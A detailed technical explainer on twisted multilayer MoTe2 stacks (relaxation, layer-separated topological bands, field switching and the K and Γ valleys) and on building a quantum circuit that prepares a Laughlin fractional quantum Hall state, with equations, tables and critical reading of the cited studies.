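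Fan and colleagues found that a stack's thickness has little effect on how much its interface distorts. When they added one layer to each side of a twisted bilayer, the interface layers kept more than 85 per cent of their displacement, and going from two layers on each side to five made almost no further difference. Continuum elasticity, the usual theory of how solids deform, predicts that the interface of a thicker stack should distort less. It treats the stack as a continuous block that gets stiffer as it gets thicker, and in which a distortion at one surface fades gradually as it spreads inwards.

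The separation is strongest between 2 and 5 degrees, which is also surprising because relaxation at the interface is most dramatic at about 1 degree and below. At those small angles, the layers form wide domains of low-energy stacking with narrow walls between them. Fan and colleagues suggest that these large domains give the strain a longer path to spread along, so the next layer can follow the interface layer. Between 2 and 5 degrees, the moiré period is short and there are no extended domains, so less stress reaches the next layer. They present this explanation as consistent with the trend but do not derive it.

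A simple spring model supports the idea. The layer next to the interface can either copy the distortion or stay nearly flat and let the interface layer slide over it. Copying means stretching and shearing the layer, which takes more energy when the moiré period L is short, because the same displacement has to build up over a shorter distance. The energy of sliding does not depend on L. If springs connect neighbouring layers, balancing the forces gives

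r + 1/r = 2 + c/L²,

where r is the ratio between the displacements of one layer and the next, and c depends on the stiffness of the layers and springs. If c is chosen to give a ratio of 4.5 at 3.89 degrees, the model gives about 1.5 at 0.96 degrees, not far from the calculated 1.3. So the dependence on angle is less surprising if the layers are treated as separate sheets instead of a continuous block.

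In the spring model, each layer moves less than the one before by the same factor, so there is no sharp boundary between two groups of layers. At 3.89 degrees, this is hard to distinguish from the two-group picture. Only 0.03 Å of displacement is left after the first step, so all the later drops combined are smaller than the first. In both pictures, layers beyond the interface stay close to their natural positions.

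Fan and colleagues also argue that the small effect of distant layers supports training on a 1+2 stack. This argument is partly circular, because they calculated the displacements with the force field trained on that stack.

The separation is absent in a bilayer, but it appears in a stack of only four layers and persists in thicker stacks. The small effect of thickness beyond four layers also qualifies the University of Washington announcement, which describes stacking virtual sheets "over and over" to create phenomena that were absent on a smaller scale.

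### Why electrons stay in separate layers

In a single MoTe2 layer, the two valleys, K and K′, have opposite spins and lie at opposite corners of the hexagon of possible momenta. 2H stacking turns each layer 180 degrees from the next, which swaps the valleys, so the highest states of neighbouring layers at K have opposite spins. Qi, Pi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chern-Selective multi-valley Flat Bands in Twisted Mono-Bilayer and Mono-Trilayer MoTe2* that this suppresses coupling between the layers, because an electron normally keeps its spin when it tunnels. At the moiré interface, the two layers point almost the same way and their spins match, so electrons can tunnel across.

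In a 2+2 stack, the electrons can therefore move between the two interface layers but hardly ever reach the outer ones. Fan and colleagues expressed this as a layer polarization:

S = P(interface layers) − P(outer layers),

where P is the probability of finding the electron in those layers. A value of 1 means that the electron is entirely in the interface layers, and −1 means that it is entirely in the outer layers. For the four highest valence bands at 2.88 degrees, S is above 0.9 or below −0.9, so at least 95 per cent of each state is in one pair of layers.

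The two pairs also have different patterns. In each layer, the electron density peaks at points that form a triangular lattice. The points in one interface layer sit between those in the other, and tunnelling links the two sets, so an electron in the interface bands moves on a honeycomb lattice. The outer layers are too far apart for tunnelling to link them, so each keeps its own triangular lattice. A twisted bilayer has the honeycomb but not the two extra triangular lattices.

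The honeycomb gives the bands their topology. Between about 2 and 3 degrees, both interface bands have a Chern number of 1 in the K valley. The bands from K′ have the opposite Chern number, as in the bilayer. The two outer bands overlap in energy, and their combined Chern number is zero.

### How the twist changes the order of the bands

The topology of the highest band depends on the twist angle. At 2.88 degrees, the first interface band is on top. At 2.65 degrees, the two outer bands have risen until they almost overlap with it. At 2.28 degrees, the outer bands are on top, separated from the first interface band by a gap.

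Added holes enter the highest band first. At 2.88 degrees, they would enter an interface band with a nonzero Chern number, the kind of band that hosts the bilayer's fractional states. At 2.28 degrees, they would first enter the outer bands, which have no overall topology, so the most obvious route to a fractional state would be lost.

The exact angles are uncertain because the bands differ by only a few meV near the crossing, and an error of that size from DFT or the relaxed positions would move the crossing to a different angle. The existence of two sets of bands is a safer prediction because it follows from the spin mismatch and does not require such precise energies.

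Fan and colleagues also found that the second interface band is very flat at 2.65 degrees, with a width of 3 meV. In the bilayer, the second band is flattest at about 2.0 degrees. Physicists are interested in the second band because earlier calculations by the Washington group and others suggest that it could host non-Abelian states. Fan and colleagues argue that the larger angle would make experiments easier. Small variations in the twist have less effect, and the moiré period shrinks from about 10 nanometres to 7.6, so the holes sit closer together and repel each other more strongly.

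In the bilayer, holes have to fill only the first band before they reach the second, which takes about two holes per moiré cell, counting both valleys. A drawback of the 2+2 stack at 2.65 degrees is that its two outer bands lie at nearly the same energy as the first interface band, so holes would fill those as well. That takes about six holes per cell, unless an electric field shifts the outer bands to a different energy or the repulsion between holes changes the order in which the bands fill.

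### Moving holes with a small electric field

An electric field perpendicular to the layers changes an electron's energy in proportion to the electron's height in the stack. The layers are about 0.7 nanometres apart, so the interface layers lie 0.35 nanometres above and below the middle, and the outer layers 1.05 nanometres. The field therefore shifts electron energies three times as much in the outer layers as in the interface layers, moving one outer band up in energy and the other down.

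The bands start so close together that a weak field can change their order. Fan and colleagues calculated that, at 2.88 degrees, a field of 3.3 millivolts per nanometre (mV/nm) brings an outer band level with the top of the first interface band. This field changes the energy by only 2.3 meV from one layer to the next. In a slightly stronger field, the outer band is on top.

To see how holes would respond, Fan and colleagues calculated the electric polarization per hole, which is the hole's charge multiplied by its average height:

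p = e × Σⱼ Pⱼzⱼ.

Here Pⱼ is the fraction of the holes in layer j and zⱼ is the height of that layer. With no field, the holes are spread evenly above and below the middle, and p is zero. In an ordinary material, a weak field produces a polarization proportional to the field's strength.

At a filling of 0.4 holes per moiré cell, the polarization's response to the electric field changes sharply at about 2.0 mV/nm. Below that field, nearly all the holes stay in the interface layers and shift gradually from one to the other. Above it, holes start to enter one outer layer, where each contributes up to three times as much polarization. They enter before the outer band reaches the top of the interface band at 3.3 mV/nm, because holes already fill the interface band from its top down to a lower energy, and the outer band only has to reach that energy.

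The effect occurs over a range of fillings, and the turning point moves to even weaker fields at a slightly smaller twist angle. At two holes per cell, Fan and colleagues found another nonlinear response, caused by the two outer bands changing order.

A field can also move holes between layers in a twisted bilayer. Anderson and colleagues showed this experimentally in *Programming Correlated Magnetic States via Gate Controlled Moiré Geometry* (2023), using a field to change the honeycomb lattice of a twisted MoTe2 bilayer into a triangular one. Tunnelling mixes the bilayer's two layers, so the field shifts the holes gradually and has to be strong enough to overcome that mixing. In the 2+2 stack, the field only has to overcome a small energy difference between bands that hardly mix. Fan and colleagues estimate that the switch takes about a tenth of the field needed in a bilayer.

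The field prediction may be too simple because the calculation ignores the repulsion between holes when it fills the bands. At 2.88 degrees, 0.4 holes per cell is about 10¹² per square centimetre. If the dielectric constant of the stack is about 10, a sheet of charge this dense produces a field of roughly 9 mV/nm on each side, several times the field at the turning point. Repulsion would tend to spread the holes over more layers, which would reduce this field. A real sample could therefore switch at a different field, and more gradually, than the model predicts.

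### The Γ valley

The layer separation depends on the highest bands coming from K and K′. MoTe2 also has valence states near zero momentum, in the Γ (gamma) valley. In a single layer, their energy is well below that of the states at K, but adding layers raises it.

The difference comes from the shape of the orbitals. *Visualizing Electronic Structure of Twisted Bilayer MoTe2 in Devices* (2025) explains that the states at K come mainly from molybdenum orbitals that lie flat in the layer and barely overlap with those in the next layer. The states at Γ come from molybdenum and tellurium orbitals that point out of the layer and overlap strongly. When two layers couple, their Γ states combine into one higher-energy and one lower-energy state. Each further layer raises the highest state a little more, while the states at K move much less. Spin does not block this coupling because both spin directions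 have nearly the same energy at Γ.

In Fan and colleagues' calculation for a 2+2 stack, all four of the highest bands have a layer polarization above 0.9 or below −0.9, which is possible only for states at K. If Γ states were the highest instead, the predictions for lightly doped samples would fail. A hole in a Γ state would spread over both layers of a 2H pair, so its layer polarization would be close to zero, and the corresponding bands have no Chern number.

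Qi and colleagues used DFT to test the effect of extra layers in 1+2 and 1+3 stacks. In the 1+2 stack, the highest Γ state was about 20 meV below the highest K state. In the 1+3 stack, the top bands from both valleys lay within 17 meV of each other at 3.89 degrees, so holes could enter bands from either valley. The K bands had Chern numbers of 1 and −1, and the Γ bands had Chern numbers of zero.

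Photoemission experiments can locate the two valleys directly. Light knocks electrons out of the sample, and the energies and directions of the escaping electrons reveal the energies and momenta they had inside. *Non-monotonic band flattening near the magic angle of twisted bilayer MoTe2* (2025) reports that the highest valence state is at K in single layers, natural 2H bilayers and twisted bilayers, and that K is further above Γ in energy in twisted bilayers than in natural ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Moiré-modulated Γ valley in twisted bilayer and twisted double-bilayer MoTe2*, measured K to be 0.11 eV above Γ in a bilayer twisted by 4 degrees, whereas in a natural bilayer the two valleys have similar energies.

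| Structure | Energy of K relative to Γ | Method and source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural 2H bilayer | Similar | Photoemission, cited by Chen and colleagues |
| Twisted bilayer, 4.0° | 110 meV higher | Photoemission, Chen and colleagues |
| 1+2 stack | About 20 meV higher | DFT, Qi and colleagues |
| 1+3 stack, 3.89° | Top bands of both valleys within 17 meV | DFT, Qi and colleagues |

These results fit together if 2H interfaces raise the Γ states much more than moiré interfaces do. In Qi and colleagues' 1+2 stack, the highest Γ states came from the 2H pair, and the single layer across the moiré interface contributed almost nothing. A 2+2 stack has two such pairs separated by a moiré interface, so its Γ states should be closer to those of the 1+2 stack than to those of the 1+3 stack, where three layers form a 2H block. This agrees with Fan and colleagues' finding that K states are on top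 in the 2+2 stack.

K's 20 meV lead over Γ is not secure because it is small compared with the likely errors. Wu and colleagues warned in *Topological insulators in twisted transition metal dichalcogenide homobilayers* (2018) that DFT might not determine the order of the valleys reliably even where it put K about 80 meV above Γ. The energy at Γ is also very sensitive to the distance between layers. Qi and colleagues found that relaxing one untwisted bilayer increased the distance from 7.0 to 7.6 Å and lowered the highest Γ state by 422 meV, or roughly 70 meV for every 0.1 Å. The choice of van der Waals correction can change the calculated distance by more than 0.1 Å.

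Chen and colleagues also made and measured 2+2 stacks, which they call twisted double bilayers. They define zero twist as the alignment in the natural crystal, where the two layers facing each other across the middle interface point in opposite directions. Their stacks at 4 and 10 degrees therefore have a moiré interface close to 2H stacking, unlike the R-type interface in Fan and colleagues' stacks. A 60-degree turn makes the facing layers point the same way, because a layer looks the same after a 120-degree turn. Fan and colleagues' 2+2 stack at 3 degrees therefore corresponds to Chen and colleagues' stack at 63 degrees.

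The photoemission analysis focused on Γ states well below the top of the valence band, where coupling between layers splits a band from the tellurium orbitals. The splitting was 586 meV in a natural four-layer crystal, 493 meV at a twist of 10 degrees, and 630 meV at 63 degrees.

To explain the change, Chen and colleagues relaxed similar structures with their own machine-learning force field and calculated the bands with DFT. The average distance between the facing tellurium layers was 3.21 Å in the natural crystal, 3.51 Å at about 4 degrees and 3.56 Å at about 10 degrees. To explain the 63-degree sample, they used a structure at exactly 60 degrees, which has no moiré pattern and had an average distance of 3.23 Å. Unfavourable stackings at a moiré interface widen the average gap, which weakens the coupling and reduces the splitting. Stronger relaxation at small angles partly offsets this.

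This supports the general account of relaxation, but the differences in distance are too small to measure directly, and the two moiré structures in the calculation lack the R-type interface that Fan and colleagues studied. It doesn't test the 4.5-to-1 ratio, because the splitting depends on the distance between layers, not on how far the atoms move sideways. The most prominent feature in constant-energy photoemission maps of the 4-degree stack surrounds Γ, but the maps can't show which valley the first holes would enter because they start too far below the top of the band.

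For the 2+2 stack, Fan and colleagues describe how K electrons divide between the layers, and Chen and colleagues describe how Γ electrons couple across them. The two accounts are compatible, and would conflict only if a measurement put Γ above K near 2.9 degrees or below.

A more serious problem is that the electrons may not separate as simply in thicker stacks. In their summary for the American Physical Society's 2026 meeting, Fan and colleagues wrote that the structural and electronic separation "persists deep into the bulk". The structural separation probably does, but Qi and colleagues' results for a 1+3 stack suggest two limits to the electronic separation. First, the Γ states should keep rising as the 2H blocks grow beyond three layers. Second, K electrons do not have to stay at the interface, because every second layer of a 2H block points the same way and has the same spin at K.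 In the 1+3 stack, the interface layer mixed with the layer two places away, while the oppositely turned layer between them took almost no part. A 2+2 stack cannot show this effect because it has only two layers on each side.

### Stacks with more than one twist

Later work has mostly explored stacks with several moiré interfaces. In an alternating stack, successive layers are twisted by the same angle in opposite directions, so the first and third layers line up. Because there are no 2H interfaces, all the layers point almost the same way, their spins match at K, and electrons can tunnel between every pair of neighbouring layers.

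The closest experiment to the PNAS study also comes from the University of Washington. In *Electrically Programmable Correlated Topology and Magnetism in a Moiré Trilayer* (2026), Beach, Baier and colleagues, including Fan, Cao and Xiao, made an alternating stack of three MoTe2 layers with twists of about 3.9 degrees. The team relaxed the structure with the thick-stack force field, then calculated the bands with DFT and fitted a continuum model, much as in the PNAS study.

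With no electric field, the first holes gathered in the middle layer on a triangular lattice. At one hole per moiré cell they formed an insulator whose density did not shift in a magnetic field, so by the Streda formula its Chern number was zero. As the team increased the electric field, the insulating state disappeared and then returned with a Chern number of −1. According to the calculations, this happens because the field brings the middle layer and one outer layer to similar energies, and the holes then move on a honeycomb lattice formed by both.

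In this honeycomb regime, the trilayer behaved much like the bilayer. Beach and colleagues found Chern numbers of −1, −2/3 and −3/5 at the matching fillings. The magnetism lasted up to about 11 kelvin at one hole per cell and 3.5 kelvin at two thirds of a hole per cell, slightly below the bilayer values. A second sample, twisted by 3.6 degrees, showed a similar pattern of magnetism.

The experiment shows that an electric field can switch a multilayer MoTe2 stack between lattices with different topology, but it does not confirm the weak switching field predicted for the 2+2 stack. Magnetism was strongest at an applied field of about 0.34 volts per nanometre. Screening reduces the field inside the stack, but with a dielectric constant of about 10 it would still be about 34 mV/nm, ten times the 3.3 mV/nm that Fan and colleagues calculated. This difference is not evidence against their prediction,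 because the trilayer's layers mix strongly and start further apart in energy.

With no field and more than one hole per cell, Beach and colleagues saw the extra holes enter the outer layers of their trilayer while the original ones stayed in the middle. The sample then became magnetic at temperatures up to about 3.5 kelvin. The team's preferred explanation is that the mobile outer holes move more easily when the spins in the middle layer line up, so their motion favours alignment. Fan and colleagues had suggested that charge or magnetic order in one set of layers could reshape the bands in another. The trilayer is an example of magnetic coupling between layers, though in a different geometry.

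Theorists do not yet agree on the details of even this simpler stack. Meng, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Supermoiré Reconstruction and Topological Mosaics in Twisted Trilayer WSe2 and MoTe2*, also combined a machine-learning force field with DFT. For the alternating MoTe2 trilayer at 3.89 degrees with no electric field, they found a Chern number of −1 for the highest K band in the most stable arrangement, whereas Beach and colleagues calculated zero. The measured insulator fits zero, although strong repulsion between holes can also produce an insulator without topology in a band with a nonzero Chern number. This disagreement between calculations of the same kind at almost the same angle is another reason for caution about the exact band order in the 2+2 stack.

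Meng and colleagues find that the highest bands in MoTe2 trilayers come from K and are separate from the Γ bands. This fits the idea that moiré interfaces raise Γ less than 2H interfaces do. In the related material WSe2, the K and Γ bands overlap in the alternating trilayer.

They also studied trilayers whose two moiré patterns do not match exactly. The patterns interfere to form a much larger one, called a supermoiré pattern, and relaxation divides the sample into domains. In a MoTe2 trilayer where both twists go the same way, the highest K band has a Chern number of −1 in the larger domains and zero in the smaller ones, so a single sample can contain regions with different topology. Meng and colleagues suggest that such domains help explain a 2026 experiment on WSe2, which found an anomalous Hall effect without exact plateaus.

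### Sliding the layers

Sliding one layer sideways in a stack of several twisted layers can change the bands, because it changes how the stack's moiré patterns line up. A twisted bilayer has only one moiré pattern, and sliding a layer just moves it. The Washington group studied this effect in a four-layer stack. In *Sliding-and-gate tunable Chern number in twisted multilayer MoTe2*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues used DFT and machine-learning force fields and found that sliding can change the Chern number from +1 to 0 and −1, and that an electric field can also change the topology.

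Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Fractional Chern insulators in alternating twisted multilayer MoTe2*, also included the repulsion between particles. They used a continuum model for the bands and exact diagonalization for up to ten particles. In an alternating trilayer at 3 degrees, the highest band had no Chern number until they applied an electric field. With an energy difference of 10 meV between neighbouring layers, its Chern number became 1. At one-third filling, the model then had three nearly equal lowest energies, as expected for a fractional state.

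When they slid the top layer by half a lattice spacing, the band kept its Chern number but the fractional state disappeared. The particles seemed to settle into a regular pattern called a charge density wave instead. Feng and colleagues attribute the change mainly to a quantity that measures how far a band differs from the lowest Landau level:

T = (1/2π) ∫ [Tr g(k) − |Ω(k)|] d²k.

Here g measures how quickly the electron's state changes with momentum k, and Ω, which determines the Chern number, is the phase shift per unit area of momentum. T is zero for the lowest Landau level, and large values of T tend to destroy fractional states. Sliding increased both T and the width of the band. To separate the two effects, Feng and colleagues artificially set the width to zero. The fractional state still appeared without sliding and disappeared with it, which suggests that the increase in T destroyed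 it.

The 3 meV band in the 2+2 stack could likewise fail to host a fractional state, despite its flatness and its Chern number.

Feng and colleagues' numbers are less certain than their general argument. They used a tunnelling strength of 8.5 meV from earlier bilayer models, whereas Beach and colleagues got 20.6 meV by fitting a similar model to a relaxed trilayer. Sliding may also be hard to control. Meng and colleagues found that relaxation enlarges the regions where the layers have their preferred alignment and shrinks the others, so a layer slid out of place would tend to move back.

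### Whether experiments have tested the predictions

No published experiment appears to have tested the PNAS study's main predictions: the layer-by-layer displacements, the change in band order between 2.88 and 2.28 degrees, and the sharp change in polarization at about 2 mV/nm. According to the university's announcement, researchers can later try to make the most promising materials "to prove out the simulations". Chen and colleagues' 63-degree sample has the right kind of interface and a suitable twist, but they analyzed deeper states in it. Beach and colleagues measured holes in an electric field, but in a stack with no 2H interface.

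The techniques needed to test this already exist. Chen and colleagues have made a 2+2 stack with the right interface, 3 degrees away from parallel, and Beach and colleagues can measure Chern numbers with light while they vary the filling and the electric field. If the calculated band order is right and the holes magnetize as they do in the bilayer, a 2+2 sample near 2.9 degrees should have an insulating state at one hole per cell, and the density at which that state appears should shift with the magnetic field. Near 2.3 degrees, the density of an insulating state at the same filling should not shift, because its holes would sit in the outer layers.

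## Turning the Laughlin state into a quantum circuit

Shen and colleagues started from a known behaviour, the Laughlin state, and had to find a sequence of gates that would produce it in a row of qubits. This reversed the problem in the MoTe2 study, where Fan and colleagues worked out how the electrons in a known material would behave.

### What fixes Laughlin's formula

Laughlin guessed the form of his wave function, but general rules allow few alternatives. The function is a product of factors (zᵢ − zⱼ)³, one for each pair of electrons, and a bell-shaped exponential. In the lowest Landau level, every wave function is a polynomial in the positions z multiplied by that exponential. According to *The plasma picture of the fractional quantum Hall effect* (2007), the polynomial must also depend only on the differences zᵢ − zⱼ for the liquid to be uniform, and the exponent of each difference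 must be odd because electrons are fermions. The electron density determines which odd number it is.

Laughlin showed this by comparing the electrons to a gas of classical charges. The probability of an arrangement is

|Ψ|² = exp(−U), with U = −6 Σ ln|zᵢ − zⱼ| + Σ |zᵢ|² / 2ℓ².

The first term in U has the form of the repulsion between charges in two dimensions, where the potential is logarithmic. The second has the form of their attraction to a uniform background of opposite charge. The charges spread out until they cancel the background, which happens at a density of 1/(6πℓ²). One flux quantum takes up an area of 2πℓ², so there is one electron for every three flux quanta. An exponent of one would fill the level, and an exponent of five would fill one fifth of it.

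The formula gives an amplitude for every set of positions. A quantum computer with one qubit per orbital needs the same state as a list of occupied orbitals. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preparation of Fractional Quantum Hall States on Quantum Computers*, write this list out for three electrons in seven orbitals on a sphere:

Ψ = (|1001001⟩ + |0101010⟩ − |0011100⟩ − √2 |1000110⟩ − √2 |0110001⟩) / √7.

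Each 1 marks an occupied orbital. If the orbitals are numbered from zero, the numbers of the occupied orbitals add up to nine in all five strings. For six electrons in sixteen orbitals, the required total is 45, and about 340 strings have that total. A circuit has to give each of those that appears in the Laughlin state the right amplitude and sign.

### Electrons on a cylinder

Shen and colleagues wrapped the electron layer into a cylinder of circumference L. With lengths in units of ℓ, orbital number j then has the form

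ψⱼ(x, y) ∝ exp(2πijy/L) × exp(−(x − 2πj/L)² / 2),

where x runs along the cylinder and y around it. Each orbital is a ring, and its momentum around the cylinder determines its position along the length. The rings form a chain with a spacing of 2π/L.

Laughlin's formula determines the length of the chain. Each electron belongs to N − 1 pairs, and each pair contributes a cubed factor, so the highest power of any electron's coordinate is 3(N − 1). Each power from zero to this maximum corresponds to one orbital, which gives 3N − 2 orbitals for N electrons.

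All these orbitals have the same kinetic energy, so the repulsion alone determines the electrons' arrangement. In this model, the repulsion acts only where two electrons meet, and its energy depends on how steeply their joint wave function rises from zero there. Laughlin's wave function rises as the cube of the distance, so its slope there is zero and the repulsion energy is exactly zero. Real electrons repel each other at all distances, and Laughlin's formula is only a very good approximation for them.

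In terms of orbitals, the energy is

H = Σⱼ Σ V_km c†ⱼ₊ₘ c†ⱼ₊ₖ cⱼ₊ₖ₊ₘ cⱼ,

where c removes an electron from an orbital and c† adds one. Each term takes two electrons that are k + m orbitals apart and moves both of them m steps towards each other, which leaves them k − m apart. The reverse moves also occur. If m is zero, neither electron moves, and the term is simply the energy of two electrons k orbitals apart. The electrons always take equal and opposite steps, which is why the sum of the occupied orbital numbers never changes.

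The strength of each term is

V_km = (16π²/L) (k² − m²) exp(−2π²(k² + m²)/L²).

The factor k² − m² is the electrons' separation before the move multiplied by their separation after it. It grows with distance because orbitals farther apart differ more in momentum, which makes the joint wave function steeper where the electrons meet. The exponential shrinks with distance because orbitals that are far apart barely overlap.

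### Thin and round cylinders

Sixteen flux quanta cover an area of 2π × 16, or about 100. A cylinder with a circumference of 10 is therefore about 10 long, and one with a circumference of 5 is about 20 long. The formula gives these strengths for the two shapes:

| Term | Effect | Round (L = 10) | Thin (L = 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V₁₀ | Repulsion between neighbours | 13.0 | 14.3 |
| V₂₀ | Repulsion two orbitals apart | 28.7 | 5.4 |
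| V₃₀ | Repulsion three apart | 24.1 | 0.23 |
| V₄₀ | Repulsion four apart | 10.7 | 0.002 |
| V₂₁ | 1001 ↔ 0110 | 17.7 | 1.8 |
| V₃₁ | 10001 ↔ 01010 | 17.5 | 0.09 |
| V₄₁ | 100001 ↔ 010010 | 8.3 | 0.0007 |
| V₃₂ | 100001 ↔ 001100 | 6.1 | 0.006 |

On the thin cylinder, the rings are far apart and the electrons can avoid nearly all the repulsion by occupying every third orbital, in the pattern 100100…1001. The only move with appreciable strength is from 1001 to 0110, which physicists call squeezing. It takes a lot of energy because it puts two electrons side by side. On the round cylinder, all eight terms have similar strengths, and no single pattern is much better than the rest.

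In *Creating and manipulating a Laughlin-type ν=1/3 fractional quantum Hall state*, Rahmani, Sung and colleagues (2020) took advantage of how simple the thin case is. If the model keeps only terms with k + m up to 3, its lowest-energy state has an exact formula. Each 1001 in the regular pattern can be squeezed into 0110, which multiplies the amplitude by −t, where t = √(V₃₀/V₁₀). Two squeezed pairs cannot share an electron, so six electrons allow only 13 strings.

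At a circumference of 5, t is 0.13 and the regular pattern makes up 92 per cent of the state, so a circuit would have very little to do. At a circumference of 10, t is 1.36 and the pattern's share falls below 3 per cent. Rahmani and colleagues designed a circuit for this model that takes only N/3 + 3 consecutive steps for N qubits. The circuit works for any t, but the model describes a round cylinder poorly.

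The shape matters because a very thin cylinder is effectively a one-dimensional wire, and the regular pattern is an ordinary charge density wave without topological order. With only sixteen orbitals, a cylinder with a very large circumference is a narrow hoop whose two edges are too close together to leave any liquid between them. Shen and colleagues therefore aimed for a circumference of about 10.

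### Cutting off the interaction

The number of terms in the full energy formula grows as the cube of the number of orbitals. A circuit with gates for all of them would be far too long, so Shen and colleagues discarded those with large k + m. To choose the cut-off, they found the lowest-energy state of each shortened model by exact diagonalization and computed its fidelity with the exact Laughlin state. Fidelity measures how closely two quantum states match, on a scale from 0 to 1. For six electrons at a circumference of 10, the fidelity was 0.80 with a cut-off of 3, 0.95 with a cut-off of 4, and nearly 1 with a cut-off of 5. At circumferences below 7, all three cut-offs worked well.

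A cut-off of 3 leaves out two of the strings in Wu and colleagues' three-electron state. Squeezing can turn 1001001 only into 0110001 or 1000110. The V₃₁ move, which first appears at a cut-off of 4, turns 0110001 into 0101010 and then into 0011100. On the sphere, these last two strings have a combined probability of 2/7, so no state built by squeezing alone could have a fidelity above 5/7, or about 0.71.

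Shen and colleagues also examined the entanglement entropy of a section of the cylinder. In a liquid like Laughlin's, this entropy should grow in proportion to the length of the section's boundary, and therefore to the circumference. With a cut-off of 3, it levelled off as the circumference increased, but with a cut-off of 4 it kept growing. This supports the cut-off of 4 more strongly than the fidelity alone does, because a state can match the Laughlin state fairly well and still lack its topological order.

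Shen and colleagues also dropped V₄₀, even though its k + m is only 4 and, at a circumference of 10, it is 83 per cent as strong as V₁₀. They argue that V₄₀ mainly shifts the energies of different arrangements and has little effect on the wave function, while V₃₁ creates arrangements that would otherwise be missing.

Omitting V₄₀ would be a serious error in an energy calculation. Because V₃₁² = V₂₀ × V₄₀, two electrons alternating between separations of four and two have a lowest energy of exactly zero. Without V₄₀, that energy falls to about −8. However, Shen and colleagues used the shortened model only to decide which kinds of gates to include. They tuned the circuit with the full formula, so the omission limits what the circuit can do but does not change its target.

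### From moves to gates

The resulting circuit is a Hamiltonian variational ansatz. "Hamiltonian" is the name for the energy formula, and "ansatz" means a trial form with adjustable numbers. The circuit has one layer of gates for each kind of term in the shortened formula, and each layer has the form

U_km = ∏ⱼ exp[−iβ_km × (the term at position j)].

The number β_km sets how strongly the layer acts. Shen and colleagues used the same β_km at every position along the chain, so the circuit has five adjustable numbers for any chain length. If every term had its own number, a sixteen-qubit circuit would have 59.

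When two electrons trade places, the wave function changes sign. Qubits don't follow this rule, so the Jordan–Wigner transformation adds it by multiplying each operation on an orbital by −1 for every occupied orbital before it. Moving an electron then requires gates on all the orbitals it passes over, as *Observing ground-state properties of the Fermi-Hubbard model using a scalable algorithm* (Stanisic et al., 2022) describes for a different electron model. In the V₂₁ and V₃₁ moves, each electron goes only to the next orbital and passes over none, so the extra signs cancel and each move involves just four qubits.

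A V₂₁ gate leaves most patterns alone and mixes two of them:

1001 → cos β × (1001) − i sin β × (0110).

Quantum computers can't perform this move on four qubits at once, so it has to be built from two-qubit gates. The standard method splits the move into eight simpler operations, each of which flips all four qubits with a different combination of phases. Each operation uses three controlled-NOT gates to collect information from the four qubits onto one of them, rotates that qubit, and then uses three more controlled-NOTs to undo the collection. Each move therefore takes 48 two-qubit gates.

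Many of these gates are redundant, because the end of one operation can cancel the beginning of the next if the two treat some of the qubits the same way. Shen and colleagues reordered the eight operations to cancel as many gates as possible, which reduced the count from 48 to 17.

The repulsion terms are much cheaper. A V₁₀ gate multiplies the amplitude by exp(−iβ) if two neighbouring orbitals are both occupied, which takes only two controlled-NOTs. From these figures, the budget for sixteen qubits is roughly as follows, with the layers in the order in which they act:

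| Layer | Effect | Positions | Two-qubit gates | Fitted β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U₂₁ | 1001 ↔ 0110 | 5 | 85 | 11.751 |
| U₃₀ | Phase for pairs three apart | 13 | 26 | 12.573 |
| U₃₁ | 10001 ↔ 01010 | 12 | 204 | 12.219 |
| U₁₀ | Phase for neighbours | 15 | 30 | 4.732 |
| U₂₀ | Phase for pairs two apart | 14 | 28 | 10.972 |

The total is 373, close to the 369 in the actual circuit. The software that assembled the circuit probably cancelled a few more gates. Without the reordering, the total would have been about 900.

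Flipping every third qubit from 0 to 1 prepares the starting pattern, 100100…1001, without any two-qubit gates. The squeezing layer comes first and acts only at every third position, because 1001 appears nowhere else in the starting pattern. The V₃₁ layer then acts along the whole chain.

The same counting explains why the team stopped at a cut-off of 4. A cut-off of 5 would add the V₄₁ and V₃₂ moves at eleven positions each, which would require at least 374 more gates. Each V₃₂ move would take more than 17 gates because each electron also passes over another orbital. The additions would more than double the circuit's length and raise the fidelity of the underlying model from 0.95 to nearly 1. Leaving out V₄₀ saved only about 24 gates.

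### Finding the five numbers

Shen and colleagues chose the five numbers by simulating the circuit without noise, calculating the energy of the resulting state from the full formula, and adjusting the numbers to make that energy as low as possible. The Laughlin state has zero energy, the lowest possible, so a lower energy generally means a closer match to it.

To make the adjustments, they used L-BFGS-B, a standard routine that follows the slope of the energy downhill and estimates its curvature to choose the size of each step. It can get stuck in a local minimum, so they combined it with basin hopping, which makes a random jump after each descent and then descends again. They allowed 100 jumps from each of 50 random starting points. This is numerical optimization, not machine learning, because it uses no training data and no model that learns to predict new cases.

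On a perfect quantum computer, the best circuit would produce a state with a fidelity of 0.93 to the exact six-electron Laughlin state. Noise in the real machine lowers this fidelity.

The fitted numbers are angles, so adding or subtracting 2π changes nothing. The squeezing angle, 11.751, is equivalent to −0.815, which turns a 1001 into 0110 with a probability of about 53 per cent. The V₃₁ angle is equivalent to −0.347 and gives its move a probability of about 12 per cent.

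Each move multiplies the amplitude by an imaginary number, but the exact state's amplitudes are real. The phase layers correct this. The angles for neighbours and for pairs two apart are within 0.03 of 3π/2 and 7π/2, both of which multiply the amplitude by i. A squeezing move creates a pair of neighbours and a V₃₁ move creates a pair two apart, so the imaginary factors cancel. For three electrons, the circuit with these angles gives all five strings the same signs as Wu and colleagues' formula.

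The remaining angle, 12.573, is almost exactly 4π, so the U₃₀ layer does almost nothing, even though V₃₀ is one of the strongest terms in the energy formula. The layer's 26 gates could probably have been left out. This supports the decision to omit V₄₀, a weaker term of the same kind. It also shows that a term's strength in the formula is a poor guide to how useful its layer is in the circuit.

### Whether the method scales

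In their 2025 preprint, Shen and colleagues listed the gates needed for up to 12 electrons and concluded that the required resources grow linearly with system size. In their counts, each additional qubit adds about 29 gates, because it adds one more position to most of the layers.

But these counts are for a single pass through the five layers, which isn't enough for a much longer chain. Each gate connects orbitals at most four apart, so one pass can spread entanglement only a limited distance and would leave the two ends of such a chain unconnected. Bravyi, Hastings and Verstraete proved more generally, in *Lieb-Robinson bounds and the generation of correlations and topological quantum order* (2006), that creating topological order with local interactions takes time proportional to the system's size. One pass is about enough for sixteen qubits, since roughly 300 of the 369 gates can affect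 any given qubit.

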